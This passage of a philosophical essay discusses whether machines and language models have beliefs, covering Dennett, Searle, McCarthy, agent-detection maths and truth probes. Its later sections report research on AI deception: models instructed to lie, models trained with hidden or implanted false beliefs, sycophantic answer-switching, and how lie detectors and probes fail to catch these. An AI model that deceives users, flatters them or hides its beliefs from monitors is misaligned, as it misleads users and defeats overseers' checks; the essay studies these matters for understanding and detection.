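Following Millikan, Dennett says the change in what the device detects depends on selection. If the Panamanian owner chose the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, it detects them from the first coin, but if it arrived by accident, its response to the first coin means nothing. Nobody finds this disturbing, because the device has only derived intentionality. Dennett says people's intentionality is derived too.

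For this he adapts a 1975 thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. He argued that our word "water" refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, even when speakers on the two planets are alike inside. So what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

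In Dennett's version, Twin Earth has animals called schmorses, which only a trained biologist can tell from horses. If we take a man called Jones there and show him one, he may falsely believe that he sees a horse, or correctly believe that he sees a schmorse. Searle, Fodor, Dretske and Burge think there is a fact about which of the two he believes, even if it is hard to discover. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, just as there may be none about the device on its first day in Panama. He puts Chisholm with Searle and Fodor, and Quine and Sellars on his own side.

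Dennett's other example makes this more plausible. The people of an imaginary tribe use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. We show them acetylene and they call it glug. Their word might mean *methane*, in which case they are wrong, or *gaseous hydrocarbon*, in which case they are right. A realist can't settle this by saying that "glug" refers to whatever natural kind the tribe has encountered, because methane and gaseous hydrocarbons both seem to be natural kinds. The tribe knows no chemistry, so it has never had a reason to choose between the two meanings. It seems reasonable to say that there is no answer yet. But the example depends on the tribe never having needed the distinction, so it doesn't show that word meanings are generally unsettled.

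### The robot that guards a sleeper

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule. A fixed building might be in the way of a new road, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and find energy. Other people have the same idea, so your robot must compete with theirs and sometimes form alliances. Because you will be asleep, it has to make its own plans, some of which may be bad. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you.

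Philosophers who deny that any artifact has original intentionality must say that this robot's intentionality derives entirely from your purpose in building it. Dennett then applies their reasoning to us. Richard Dawkins had described living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Our genes can't plan or act quickly, but bodies with brains can, and genes that helped to build such bodies spread. If the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to protect you, ours is derived too, because we exist as a result of bodies like ours helping genes to spread. We can still have goals that don't help our genes to spread, just as the robot can have goals that don't protect you.

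Dennett accepts that genes have no thoughts from which we could borrow meaning. He says that our intentionality derives from natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. But there are reasons why selection favoured one design over another, and he thinks these are enough to give our inner states functions, and so meanings. This also avoids an endless regress in which every source of meaning needs another source. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett later took up a phrase from a nineteenth-century critic, who complained that on Darwin's theory one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it, which Dennett thinks is exactly what Darwin discovered.

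Dennett accepts two consequences of this view. The first is that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, since the meaning of the coin machine's state changed without any change inside it. The second is that if two accounts of what a state is for are equally good, there is no fact about what it means. For example, he says the panda's "thumb", which developed from a wrist bone, is no more *really* a wrist bone than it is a thumb.

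Searle has a good reply. He never said that artifacts can't have intentionality of their own, and he allows that an artificial nervous system might. He would object that the sleeper's robot runs a program, and the fact that we evolved is irrelevant to that objection. He also considered a robot that has a brain-shaped computer and behaves indistinguishably from a person. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to it as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks that once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, we would regard it as an ingenious dummy.

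Dennett's argument also depends on an ambiguity in "derived", which can describe where a capacity came from or how something gets its meaning. A child gets her eyes from evolution, but she sees with them in her own right. Similarly, natural selection may explain why we have thoughts without giving them their meaning in the way readers give meaning to marks on paper, since nobody interprets our thoughts as a reader interprets a page. Dennett can answer that the realist must still explain what fixes the meaning of a thought, and the frog example shows how difficult that is.

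Fodor agreed with Searle that the coin machine has only derived intentionality, and he thought the example irrelevant to minds. He found the appeal to evolution "thoroughly unsatisfying". He later argued that because selection has no mind, it can't favour catching flies over catching small dark things if the two have always gone together. Dennett accepts that selection often doesn't distinguish between such descriptions, and concludes that meaning is to that extent unsettled. Fodor concludes instead that meaning must come from something other than selection. He therefore needs his own theory of where it comes from, and his rule about horses and cows has not persuaded many people.

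Dretske's position lies between theirs. He told Dennett that we could build an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality by learning, but not one that had it from the start. On this view, the sleeper's robot might begin with borrowed meanings and have its own after some years of finding fuel. Dennett objects that if learning can produce original intentionality in one lifetime, natural selection can produce it over the history of a species. This is a fair objection to Dretske's rejection of innate beliefs, but not to his claim that the robot could acquire its own meanings by learning.

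### Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Because we imagine being the man in the Chinese room, we find it obvious that he understands no Chinese. The English stories make sense to him, while the Chinese ones look like squiggles. This reliance on the man's experience reflects Searle's view that intentionality depends on consciousness. In 1979 he wrote that only beings capable of conscious states are capable of intentional states, and admitted that he didn't know how to demonstrate it.

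Searle accepts that a belief can be unconscious. A sleeping woman, for example, can still believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Searle compares this belief with the fatty coating on the nerve fibres in her brain. She is aware of neither, but he counts the belief as mental because it *could* become conscious, while the coating never could. This fits how we usually speak, but it doesn't explain what makes her belief be about the Eiffel Tower while she is asleep. If some pattern in her brain does that, one can ask why a similar pattern in a machine that is never conscious couldn't do it too.

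Some philosophers go further and hold that only conscious states have original intentionality. Kriegel, for example, has argued that all other intentionality derives from that of conscious experience. The attraction of this view is that it might provide the fact that Dennett says is missing. Kripke's book on Wittgenstein (1982) contains a puzzle about addition that shows why. Define "quus", written $\oplus$, as follows:

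$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If someone has only added numbers smaller than 57, all her past answers fit "quus" as well as "plus". With a calculator, we can ask what its designers intended. But most people feel that they *know* they mean plus, and Kripke has some sympathy with this feeling. If our thoughts had only derived meaning, we would have to study our history to find out what we mean, which seems absurd.

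The feeling of knowing is strong, but it isn't enough to support the realist's view. Horses and schmorses look the same, so Jones's experience on Twin Earth may be exactly like his experience at home. If so, experience alone can't make his belief about horses rather than schmorses. A defender of the view can say that experience only fixes how the animal appears to Jones, and that his surroundings determine which kind of animal his belief is about. But surroundings can also connect an unconscious machine's states with horses.

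Dennett thinks that consciousness is an advanced product of evolution that came long after aboutness, and that cognitive science shouldn't start with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can also hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. They can then accept that nobody in the room consciously understands the Chinese stories while allowing that something there may understand them. They still have to explain how understanding a story differs from matching its characters. One possible difference is a connection to the things the story describes, such as real hamburgers. A robot could have that connection without being conscious, but it is less clear whether a language model could get it from text alone.

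## Predicting AI systems by attributing beliefs and desires

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) thought we could decide when to attribute beliefs to a machine without first settling where its states get their meaning. He called an attribution *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

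McCarthy considers it legitimate to attribute beliefs to a simple thermostat, but not very useful, since engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without doing so. He credits the thermostat with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and with the goal that the room should be OK. He admits that he does this partly to provoke people who find such talk sloppy.

Attributing beliefs to thermostats became more useful when the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had *tried* to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Each hypothesis pointed to a different part of the system to inspect.

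McCarthy argues that attributing beliefs to a computer program can be useful even when we have its full text and could predict its behavior by simulating it. The simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and we usually can't observe what state the program is in. We may also be able to infer something general from its beliefs and goals that no finite number of simulations would show. A programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking for the code that caused it.

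McCarthy also imagines robots that live inside the Game of Life. Like Nozick's Martians, they know the rule of their world and its starting state, but they can't simulate the whole of their world as fast as it runs. Nor can they have a quick method of prediction that always works, because a robot could use it to predict its own next move and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a robot competing with others in this world would need to attribute beliefs and purposes to them. If he is right, only an observer outside our world could do without attributing beliefs.

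McCarthy gives criteria for judging a set of attributed beliefs as a whole, so that we can't attribute whatever beliefs we like. The set should include the obvious consequences of its members, be as consistent as possible, and change in a reasonable way as the machine receives information. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe what it asserts, unless we also attribute to it a goal that involves lying. We should attribute as few beliefs as will account for what it does, and therefore none to a stone. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) also ruled out attributions like the one made by a man who says "This terminal hates me!" and hits it.

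### Agent or device

McCarthy left his criteria vague on purpose. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) replace them with a calculation. They leave out the design stance and describe a system both as a *device*, by specifying how it responds to each input, and as an *agent*, by giving it a goal and assuming that it usually takes the best available action towards that goal. They then calculate which description better predicts what the system did.

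If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule tells us what to think after watching the system:

$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(\text{device}\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

For example, suppose that the system makes five moves. The agent description gave each of them a probability of 0.9, and the device description gave each a probability of 0.25. The odds in favour of an agent are then:

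$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.25}\right)^5=3.6^5\approx 605$$

That is about 605 to 1. Someone who initially thought a device was a thousand times more likely would still favour it, but only by about five to three.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They described the triangle both as a device that responds only to its own last move and whatever is directly in front of it, and as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. They scored each description by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's moves, so a lower score is better. We can turn the difference between two scores into odds.

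| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

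The triangle that takes nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, because its route is hard to explain as a series of reactions. This supports Dennett's claim that the intentional stance can work for systems that aren't ideally rational. Another triangle turns whenever it meets a wall. Describing it as a device predicts its behavior far better than saying that it wants to avoid walls.

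The random triangle shows a weakness of the method. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one in four would score 138.6, which is better than either description. Neither description helps predict what this triangle does, yet the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because the method assumes that one of the two descriptions is correct.

The result also depends on which kinds of agent we consider. In another trial, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If we assume that an agent never changes its goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If we allow agents to change goals occasionally, the same moves give odds of about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent. Such large odds don't mean we can be very confident, because they compare only the descriptions we thought to include.

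Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much computation the observer can do. A long enough device description can contain a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so an observer with unlimited time can describe any agent as a device just by adding that program to the description. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. But if the time spent on planning isn't counted for agent descriptions, almost everything may look like an agent, and they have to add a handicap to agent descriptions to compensate. They accept that this makes the answer subjective. Dennett would say that the pattern is there for any observer, even one who doesn't need to use it.

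Matt MacDermott and colleagues developed a later measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Roughly, it measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by supposing it pursues a certain goal. A system that acts at random scores zero, which solves the problem of the random triangle. But somebody still has to supply the candidate goals and a model of the system's surroundings. This is manageable for a triangle among balloons, but much harder for a system that writes about anything its users ask.

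The complexity of a system's mechanism doesn't settle whether it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that one network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could choose good moves just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A full description of those reactions would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is very short.

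In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) disagrees about simple game-playing programs. He thinks we should attribute choices to a system only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than any other description. He argues that a chess computer doesn't qualify because we can describe it by a rule that takes each position to the next one. But he admits in a footnote that we may not have eliminated the goal if we have to mention the program's objective to state the rule. This point seems more important than the main argument, because a rule that didn't mention the objective would have to list a move for every position, and nobody could use it.

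List also departs from Dennett by treating successful prediction as only evidence that a system is a believer, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires *is* a believer. List can therefore say that a machine which looked up all its replies in a table would fool us without believing anything. But he then has to say what further fact our success is evidence of. He defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, so this fact is presumably about what goes on inside the system.

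### What the believer would be

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and often trained further to act as an assistant. To take the intentional stance towards one, we must first decide what we are trying to predict, because the same network can carry on many conversations at once. In one it may write as a Victorian doctor who blames cholera on bad air, and in another it may explain that a bacterium causes cholera. If the network is the believer, it has contradictory beliefs about cholera. But it is usually consistent within each conversation, so it is not irrational in the ordinary way.

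List argues that the agent is the whole system that the computer and its software implement, never the physical computer, just as a person makes choices and her brain doesn't. This doesn't settle whether there is one such system or one for each conversation.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favors the view that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the record of a particular conversation, not to the network or a piece of hardware. On this view, the doctor and the assistant are two entities, and neither has contradictory beliefs about cholera. Each new conversation also creates a new entity, even if it sounds familiar.

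Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, discusses users who think they have "awakened" a lasting character in a chatbot, with a name such as Aura or Nova. They often say that the character has its own beliefs and projects. Congdon connects this trend with an especially flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in early 2025. Congdon is suspicious of these awakenings but grants that we do seem to be talking to something with a fairly persistent identity when we use ChatGPT or Claude.

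Treating the character as the believer works well for prediction, since anyone who knows what Aura is like can guess what Aura will say next. But readers of a detective story can also predict what the detective will do from what he believes, even though he doesn't exist and the author invented his beliefs. Unlike the detective, a chatbot character answers questions, and nobody has written its lines in advance. We can still ask whether there is a believer behind it, as the author is behind the detective.

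Chalmers avoids part of this problem by using the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it really does. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects to the stronger view that being interpretable in this way is all there is to having mental states, because it attributes too many of them to artificial systems. The objection doesn't apply to quasi-beliefs, which needn't be mental states. The term is therefore convenient for predicting what a chatbot will do without deciding whether it has beliefs, but it doesn't help determine whether Dennett was right that having beliefs requires nothing more than being interpretable in this way.

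### Agents with a diary

The strongest candidates for having beliefs may be AI systems that combine a language model with a lasting memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call them language agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file in plain English that begins with its job, relationships and goals. As the inhabitant moves around, the program adds descriptions of what it observes. The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. The inhabitant acts on the plan but can revise it when something unexpected happens.

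One inhabitant's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The inhabitant went round the town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers. It would be hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Someone who had read only the goal could have predicted the invitations, which makes the inhabitant more like Dennett's mouse than his lectern.

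Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of belief and ask what each implies about such agents.

| Theory of belief | What a believer needs | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions (Stalnaker) | A tendency to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretation (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of its beliefs and desires | Yes |
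| Representation (Fodor) | Inner states that are true or false, cause behaviour and fit everyday psychology | Yes |
| Everyday roles (Lewis) | States that fit the platitudes about belief | Yes |
| Human psychology | States that work as scientists find human beliefs work | Perhaps not |
| Dispositions that include experiences (Schwitzgebel) | A tendency to have certain conscious experiences as well as to act and think in certain ways | Only borderline, if they aren't conscious |

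The most surprising case is Fodor's theory, which requires sentences in the head that cause behaviour. A language agent has sentences in a file that cause its behaviour, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agent's language of thought is English. Nobody has found such sentences in a human brain, so on this theory the evidence for belief is in one respect better for the language agents in Smallville than for humans.

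But the file can't contain everything the inhabitant would have to believe. The inhabitant plans to invite people because parties need guests, which nobody needs to have written down. Such knowledge comes from the network, where there are no English sentences to read. Searle would add that the sentences in the file have only derived intentionality. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the file, unlike a diary in a drawer, guides what the agent does. This difference is real, but Searle and Dennett would disagree about whether it is enough to give the sentences a meaning of their own.

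The agreement among several of these theories is also not independent support, because they all rely mainly on behavioural criteria. Anyone who rejects those criteria has reason to reject them all. The designers of language agents took the division into observations, goals and plans from everyday psychology, so it isn't surprising that the agents fit Lewis's theory. The toy with two switches fitted a three-sentence theory of the dog for the same reason, though a language agent fits a far larger theory.

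The argument does show that anyone who denies that language agents have beliefs has to reject several popular theories or add a condition to them. The most natural condition to add is consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if intelligent aliens visited us, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also separates the two questions and recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing beliefs and desires.

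### Beliefs that change with the conversation

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept something close to Dennett's account. On their view, a system believes something to the extent that treating it as believing it helps us predict what it will do. They think this often works. For example, a programmer may notice that Gemini, Google's language model, *thinks* she is using one software tool when she is using another. She immediately knows what to add to her instructions.

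Their doubts concern harder cases. We usually predict an action from a belief and a desire, but if we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can also infer what it believes. We can make good guesses about what animals want, since most of them want to eat, escape, fight or mate. We have no such list for language models. Saying that a model wants to reduce the errors it made in training is like saying that a rabbit wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which isn't something a rabbit thinks about.

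Suppose a model tells a customer that a shop is open. It may believe this and want to inform him. It may believe the shop is closed and want to mislead him. Or it may have no view and want to please him, because he obviously hopes the shop is open. All three accounts predict the same sentence. McCarthy's rule that a machine believes what it asserts doesn't help us choose between them, because he made an exception for machines with a goal that involves lying.

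To test whether a person believes what she says, we would look for an action that conflicts with it. If she says that the shop is open but doesn't send her delivery van there, we suspect that she doesn't believe it. A model that only converses produces assertions but no other actions, so when two of its assertions contradict each other, it isn't clear which to treat as its belief. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents that write software or use other tools, because their actions can conflict with their assertions.

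The beliefs attributed to AI systems may also be less stable than those of people or animals. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then described itself as Qwen, and they found it very hard to change this without strong evidence or something close to a trick. But when they gave Gemini elaborate fictional roles from a set of test scenarios, told it that it could stop role-playing, and asked it about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini.

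Smith and colleagues conclude that the instruction about Qwen probably changed what the model believed, while the fictional scenarios only gave it a role to play. One objection is that Gemini may just have been obeying, since models learn to follow instructions. They reply that obedience should have produced the same persistence when Gemini was told to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to pretend to be a much less plausible character, and it didn't.

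This is good evidence because it compares the model's behaviour in two situations that differ in only one respect. But it doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the model is simply obeying. "You are Qwen" and "Pretend to be Qwen" are different instructions, and a model that followed each exactly would drop the role more easily when told it was a pretence. A spy ordered never to break cover would also keep to her story. Smith and colleagues admit that questioning a model is least reliable when it is keeping up a lie, which is when we would most like to know what it believes.

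If the instruction did change Gemini's belief, the case also fits Chalmers's view fairly well. The instruction didn't affect other conversations with Gemini, so it is more natural to say that the entity in that conversation came to believe it was Qwen than to say that the whole network did.

Some of the vagueness is harmless. Smith and colleagues give the example of a man who arrives at his office and says he left his keycard at home. Perhaps nobody can say whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, but we don't conclude that he has no beliefs about it. But if he said he had left it at home or on the train depending on which a colleague had just suggested, we would begin to doubt that he had any belief about where it was.

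### Text written by believers

A more general objection is that language models learn from text written by people, who have beliefs. Such text is usually coherent, gives reasons and responds to evidence. Any model that predicts it well will produce similar text, so its output will read as if a believer wrote it, whether or not the model believes anything.

We can put this objection in terms of the calculation for agents and devices. Suppose that one hypothesis is that a model has beliefs, and another is that it only imitates people who do. If both give a probability of 0.9 to each of five sensible replies, the odds don't change at all:

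$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.9}\right)^5=1$$

Behaviour is evidence for one hypothesis over the other only if the two predict it differently. Even a thousand sensible replies would not help if both hypotheses predict them. The remark "I believe that it will rain" is particularly weak evidence, since many people have written sentences like it.

The objection also explains why a model's opinions might change with the conversation. The writers of its training text disagreed with one another, so a good predictor has to produce whatever the apparent author would say. If it is continuing a letter by a believer in a flat Earth, it should write that the Earth is flat. List reports a similar criticism, that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" whose outputs fit its inputs statistically, and that its inconsistent answers to different users are evidence against stable beliefs.

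Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that having beliefs might be a good way to predict text. An investor or a traveller from Prague to Toronto does better with accurate beliefs about the world, although neither seeks accuracy for its own sake. A system that has to predict what people write about journeys might likewise do better if it had something like a map. They consider it largely an empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

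This reply seems right, though incomplete. If we know that a system learned to predict text, we know what it was rewarded for but not how it succeeds. Children also learn to talk from believers, and we don't treat their remarks as mere imitation for that reason. But a child wants things before she can talk, and we can check what she says against where she goes and what she reaches for. For a language model we have to construct such checks. A useful one would be a problem that nobody has written about, which a system could solve by keeping track of the facts but not by only continuing familiar phrases. Even if the system solved it, the critic could say that it had learned a more general way of imitating people. At some point, though, the critic no longer predicts different behavior and is only describing the same abilities in other words.

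Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no literal meaning because it lacks the intentions that meaning requires. If they are right, the model never asserts anything, so we can't treat what it writes as assertions that give evidence of its beliefs. But we could still predict what text it will produce, and what it will do if we connect it to tools.

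### How readily people take the stance

People may attribute beliefs to machines without checking whether this predicts anything. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people 34 short picture stories about a robot called iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between two explanations, one about the robot's mechanism and one about what it wanted or thought. The average answer was about 41 on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

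People leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation but were quite willing to give the mental one. The robot in the pictures didn't talk, and people might well have leaned more towards mental explanations for a machine that answers in fluent sentences. The experiment measured what people find natural to say about iCub, not whether the mental explanations would have helped them predict what the robot did next.

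In "The Problem with Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, Dennett argued that we can hardly help taking the intentional stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and that even experts find this hard to resist. He thought companies that let machines pass for people were doing something as destructive as forging money. He wanted the law to punish them, and wanted AI systems to carry something like the hidden marks that protect banknotes.

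This is consistent with Dennett's view that anything we can reliably predict from the stance is a believer. His complaint was about machines that pass as *people*, and he had never held that every believer is a person. On his account, a chess computer has beliefs without being a person. The essay does bring out a danger in the stance that a chess player doesn't face, since she knows that the computer is trying to beat her. Someone who confides in a chatbot may repeatedly predict, correctly, that it will say something kind, and conclude that it wants her to be happy. The same replies would also fit a system whose only goal was to keep her talking.

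## What the insides of language models show about belief and reference

A language model that has beliefs and one that only imitates believers might write the same replies but differ internally. This difference matters to critics of Dennett such as Block and List, who deny that predictable behaviour is enough to make something a believer.

Researchers also have a practical reason to look inside a language model. To find out whether a woman thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers who have a copy of the network can read every number in it, change one, and run it again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a brain.

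### How a probe works

A language model splits a sentence into words or parts of words and turns each into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Many layers of computation then change these vectors. Each vector can take in information from earlier words but not from later ones, so only the last word's vector can depend on the whole sentence. If the network computes whether the sentence is true, the result should be in that last vector.

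A probe is a small separate program that sees only this vector and has to say whether the sentence was true. Researchers build and test one as follows:

1. They write many sentences and label each as true or false.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the last word's vector, $h$, at one of the later layers.
3. They fit a classifier. The simplest kind gives each number in $h$ a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

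$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

4. They test the probe on a topic that was not in the training sentences.
5. They test it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

The weights $w$ define a direction in vector space. The probe scores a sentence by how far its vector lies in that direction, which is why researchers speak of "truth directions".

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained somewhat more complicated probes on 6,084 sentences about six topics, including "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." They tested the probes on new topics but not on negations. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on Meta's LLaMA 30b and added negations (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023). The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers.

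| Training sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics, tested on ordinary sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Other topics, tested on negated sentences | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| All topics, plus negated sentences on the other subject, tested on negated sentences | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 37 per cent means the probes' errors were systematic. They presumably rated "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true because it resembles a true sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a program trained to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to tell grass from sand instead.

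More negations in the training data would remove this fault. But researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and nearly all of those are also commonly believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected either property rather than truth could still score very well.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their method uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives these the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, its penalty is:

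$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method on LLaMA, the penalties were very low but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, because it had learned to detect the word "not".

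Consistency doesn't single out truth, even if the word "not" is better hidden from the probe. The probability that a sentence is true *and commonly believed*, and the probability that it is false *or not commonly believed*, also add up to one. The classifier in *Truth is Universal*, designed after these failures, reaches 94 per cent accuracy on simple true and false statements. It handles negation better, but a high score on settled facts doesn't show whether it has found truth or the combination of truth and common belief.

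### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an inner state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements:

- *Accuracy*: on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the state is mostly right.
- *Coherence*: the state respects logic and survives rephrasing. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup."
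- *Uniformity*: we can read the state in the same way whether the topic is cities or numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, as a believer would, to decide what to write.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the need for the last requirement with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew forecasts prices very well by reversing whatever the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe could similarly extract true answers that the model never acts on.

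Of the four requirements, uniformity is the least convincing as a condition on belief. A model might store arithmetic and geography differently and still believe things about both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this requirement is pragmatic and that what counts as uniform will change as methods improve.

### What the probes of 2025 and 2026 found

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of sentence: definitions, empirical facts, logical truths, facts within fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of good and bad conduct (such as "I told the jury the correct information"). They measured how often a probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of sentence it was trained on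 and did well on the other four.

They then collected cases of flattery. The model first answered a science question on its own, then got the same question with a note in which a user claimed expertise and gave a different answer. The researchers kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of sentence scored only about 0.55 on these cases. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so the information was in the network, but a probe trained on ordinary facts didn't detect it.

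These results are good on accuracy and mixed on uniformity, and the success with fiction is also a reason for doubt. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a belief is defective if it is not true, whereas there is nothing wrong with thinking of Frodo as carrying a ring that never existed. Telling a jury the correct information is a good deed, not a true sentence. A probe that treats fiction and good deeds the same way as a fact about the boiling point of water may be detecting something closer to "acceptable to say".

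Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give the same Llama model false beliefs. They trained it on 40,000 invented documents that took a falsehood for granted, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, along with as many ordinary web pages. The model then tended to use the falsehood when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's repair costs, and it usually defended the falsehood when another model argued against it. When the researchers only stated the falsehood in the model's instructions, the model also used it in such tasks but often gave it up when challenged.

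A truth probe didn't detect this difference. In both cases, it mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most outrageous falsehoods. The probe gave the same result for a claim the model would defend and one it would drop, which is strong evidence against inferring belief from a probe alone. The trained model also wasn't fully coherent. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

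Lies are a harder test, because what a lying model writes is supposed to differ from what it believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and found that the detectors did better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, every detector based on inner activity or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82 per cent, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

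von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tried failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given in the same role. If the character is the believer, as Chalmers's view of chatbots suggests, a probe that followed the character's beliefs wouldn't be making a mistake. But a probe may also fail because it never tracked anyone's beliefs.

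Even a reliable reading of a model's state may be taken at the wrong time. Suppose a model in a guessing game says it has chosen a secret word, and researchers later question it to find out which. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the answer may show only which word the model favours when questioned. If the answer changes during the game, that doesn't show that the model changed its mind, since it may never have chosen a word.

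### Changing the inner state

None of these probes shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the inner state and see whether the output changes accordingly. The clearest example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activity whether a given square held a black piece. When the researchers altered that activity to match a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece there.

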